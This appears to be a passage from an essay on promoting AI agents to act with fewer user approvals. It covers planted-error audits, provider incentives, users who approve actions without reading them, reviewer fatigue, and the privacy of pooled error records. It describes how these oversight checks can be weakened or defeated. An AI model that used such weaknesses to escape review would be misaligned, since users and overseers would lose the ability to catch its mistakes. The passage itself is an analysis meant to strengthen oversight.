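Providers have a reason to promote agents early, because an agent that asks less is more convenient and gets more use. They also decide what counts as a failure, and could make the planted errors too easy to catch. If a user catches 80% of the planted errors but only half of the agent's real mistakes, 74 clean replies rule out failure rates above about 8%, not 5%. AWS, like Weber and Taneja, has a commercial interest, since it sells the services in its pattern. These interests don't make the designs wrong, but an outside auditor should be able to inspect the planted errors and see how many promotions ended in demotion. A provider that paid for its agent's mistakes would also have more reason to be careful.

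Users can defeat the scheme on their own. Someone who wants fewer prompts can approve 74 replies in a few minutes without reading them. According to *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services*, an agent whose user approves its actions without reviewing them is working at a higher stage than its setting indicates. Planted errors would expose careless approval, but the user can still ignore the result or switch to a product that doesn't check.

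Refusing the promotion may then achieve little, because the same user will keep approving everything. It may be better to enforce caps and ask for fewer approvals. *Oversight Has a Capacity* found that safety peaked when software sent only some of an agent's actions to a person who could tire. Promoting routine replies might therefore help the user read payment requests properly. This favors promoting the least harmful classes first, even if their record is imperfect.

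Pooled records could fill the gap for payments, but they would give the provider a detailed account of people's mistakes and corrections. An edit to a reply or the name of a narrow action class, such as "rearranging chemotherapy", may reveal an illness. *Making Agents More Consistent* leaves open whether software can pool such records without leaking one customer's data into decisions about another. A provider could collect only totals for broad classes, such as purchases under $20. That would reveal less about each customer, but the figures would be less useful to people who make unusual purchases.
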